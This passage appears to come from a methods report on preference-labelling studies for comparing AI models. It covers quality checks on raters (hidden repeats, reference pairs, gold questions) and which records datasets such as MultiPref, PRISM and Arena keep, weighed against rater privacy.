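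With **hidden repeats**, each rater judges two comparisons from the first session again in the second. If raters repeat 80% of their choices, the margin of error on that rate is about four percentage points for the whole pool, but two repeats are far too few to judge an individual rater. The company leaves the second labels out of the win rate so that the repeated prompts don't count twice.

**Reference pairs.** The company saves 40 pairs of answers from older models, and each rater sees four of them. Every pair receives 24 labels, enough to show where raters disagree. Raters also say whether the better answer is good enough, so the company can look for changes in absolute standards. The margin of error for comparing new and returning raters in week 4 is up to nine points, so only a large shift would be clear. The comparison of A and B doesn't depend on the reference pairs, because raters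 always see the two models together. The saved pairs would be more useful as a baseline if the company ran another study later.

The company gives each rater four **gold questions** and excludes anyone who misses at least two. A rater who answers gold questions correctly 95% of the time has a 1.4% chance of being excluded, and one who guesses has a 69% chance. A longer test would catch more guessers but leave less time for comparisons.

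The checks take up a third of the 7,200 labels. At $0.70 per label, they cost $1,680 of the $5,040 labelling total, excluding recruitment.

The company should decide on the exclusion rules and the main analysis before it sees the results. It should also report the win rate with and without the excluded raters, so readers can see whether excluding them changes the winner.

### What a dataset should record

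Other researchers can check these controls only if the dataset preserves the necessary records. The reporting checklist by Ramírez and colleagues was designed for experiments, but they expect ordinary labelling projects to raise a subset of the same issues. For preference data, the most important records are:

| Record | What others can check | Privacy risk |
|---|---|---|
| A code for each rater | Concentration of labels, self-agreement and drift | Links all of one person's opinions |
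| Date, position in the session and time taken | Learning, fatigue and mixing of models | Reveals working habits |
| Recruitment route, entry tests and quotas | Who could join the pool | Can narrow down a person's identity |
| Skips and exclusions, with reasons | Whether cleaning removed a point of view | Can mark someone as a poor worker |
| Model versions, answer positions and each pair's chance of appearing | Whether the comparison was fair | Little, apart from personal details in prompts |

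A new random code for each person is safer than an ID from a crowdsourcing site, which could connect the labels to other studies. The company can replace exact times with the week, the item's position and the number of seconds taken. Researchers could still study learning without knowing what time of day someone worked.

Background details are harder to protect. Sorting 240 raters by three age groups, two genders and four regions gives 24 groups of ten on average. Adding four levels of education leaves an average of two or three people in each. The company could publish broad categories and give researchers access to the finer ones only under an agreement. It should also tell raters what it will release before they begin, since their choices may reveal political or religious views.

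Open preference datasets provide some of these records, but unevenly. MultiPref identifies its raters, but HelpSteer2 doesn't. *ResponseRank* describes MultiPref as having four labels for each comparison, two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowd workers, along with the strength of each preference and separate ratings for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness.

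PRISM includes profiles of its raters, while Community Alignment has multiple raters judge some of the same prompts. Zhang and colleagues report that 44% of Community Alignment's annotations include a written explanation. These explanations can help distinguish a considered minority view from a careless choice, but they may also contain personal details.

Arena's published log lacks prompts and voters' backgrounds, and releasing them for every voter would expose many private conversations. A smaller study of volunteers who agree to share this information would be a safer way to find out whether Arena's voters resemble a wider population.
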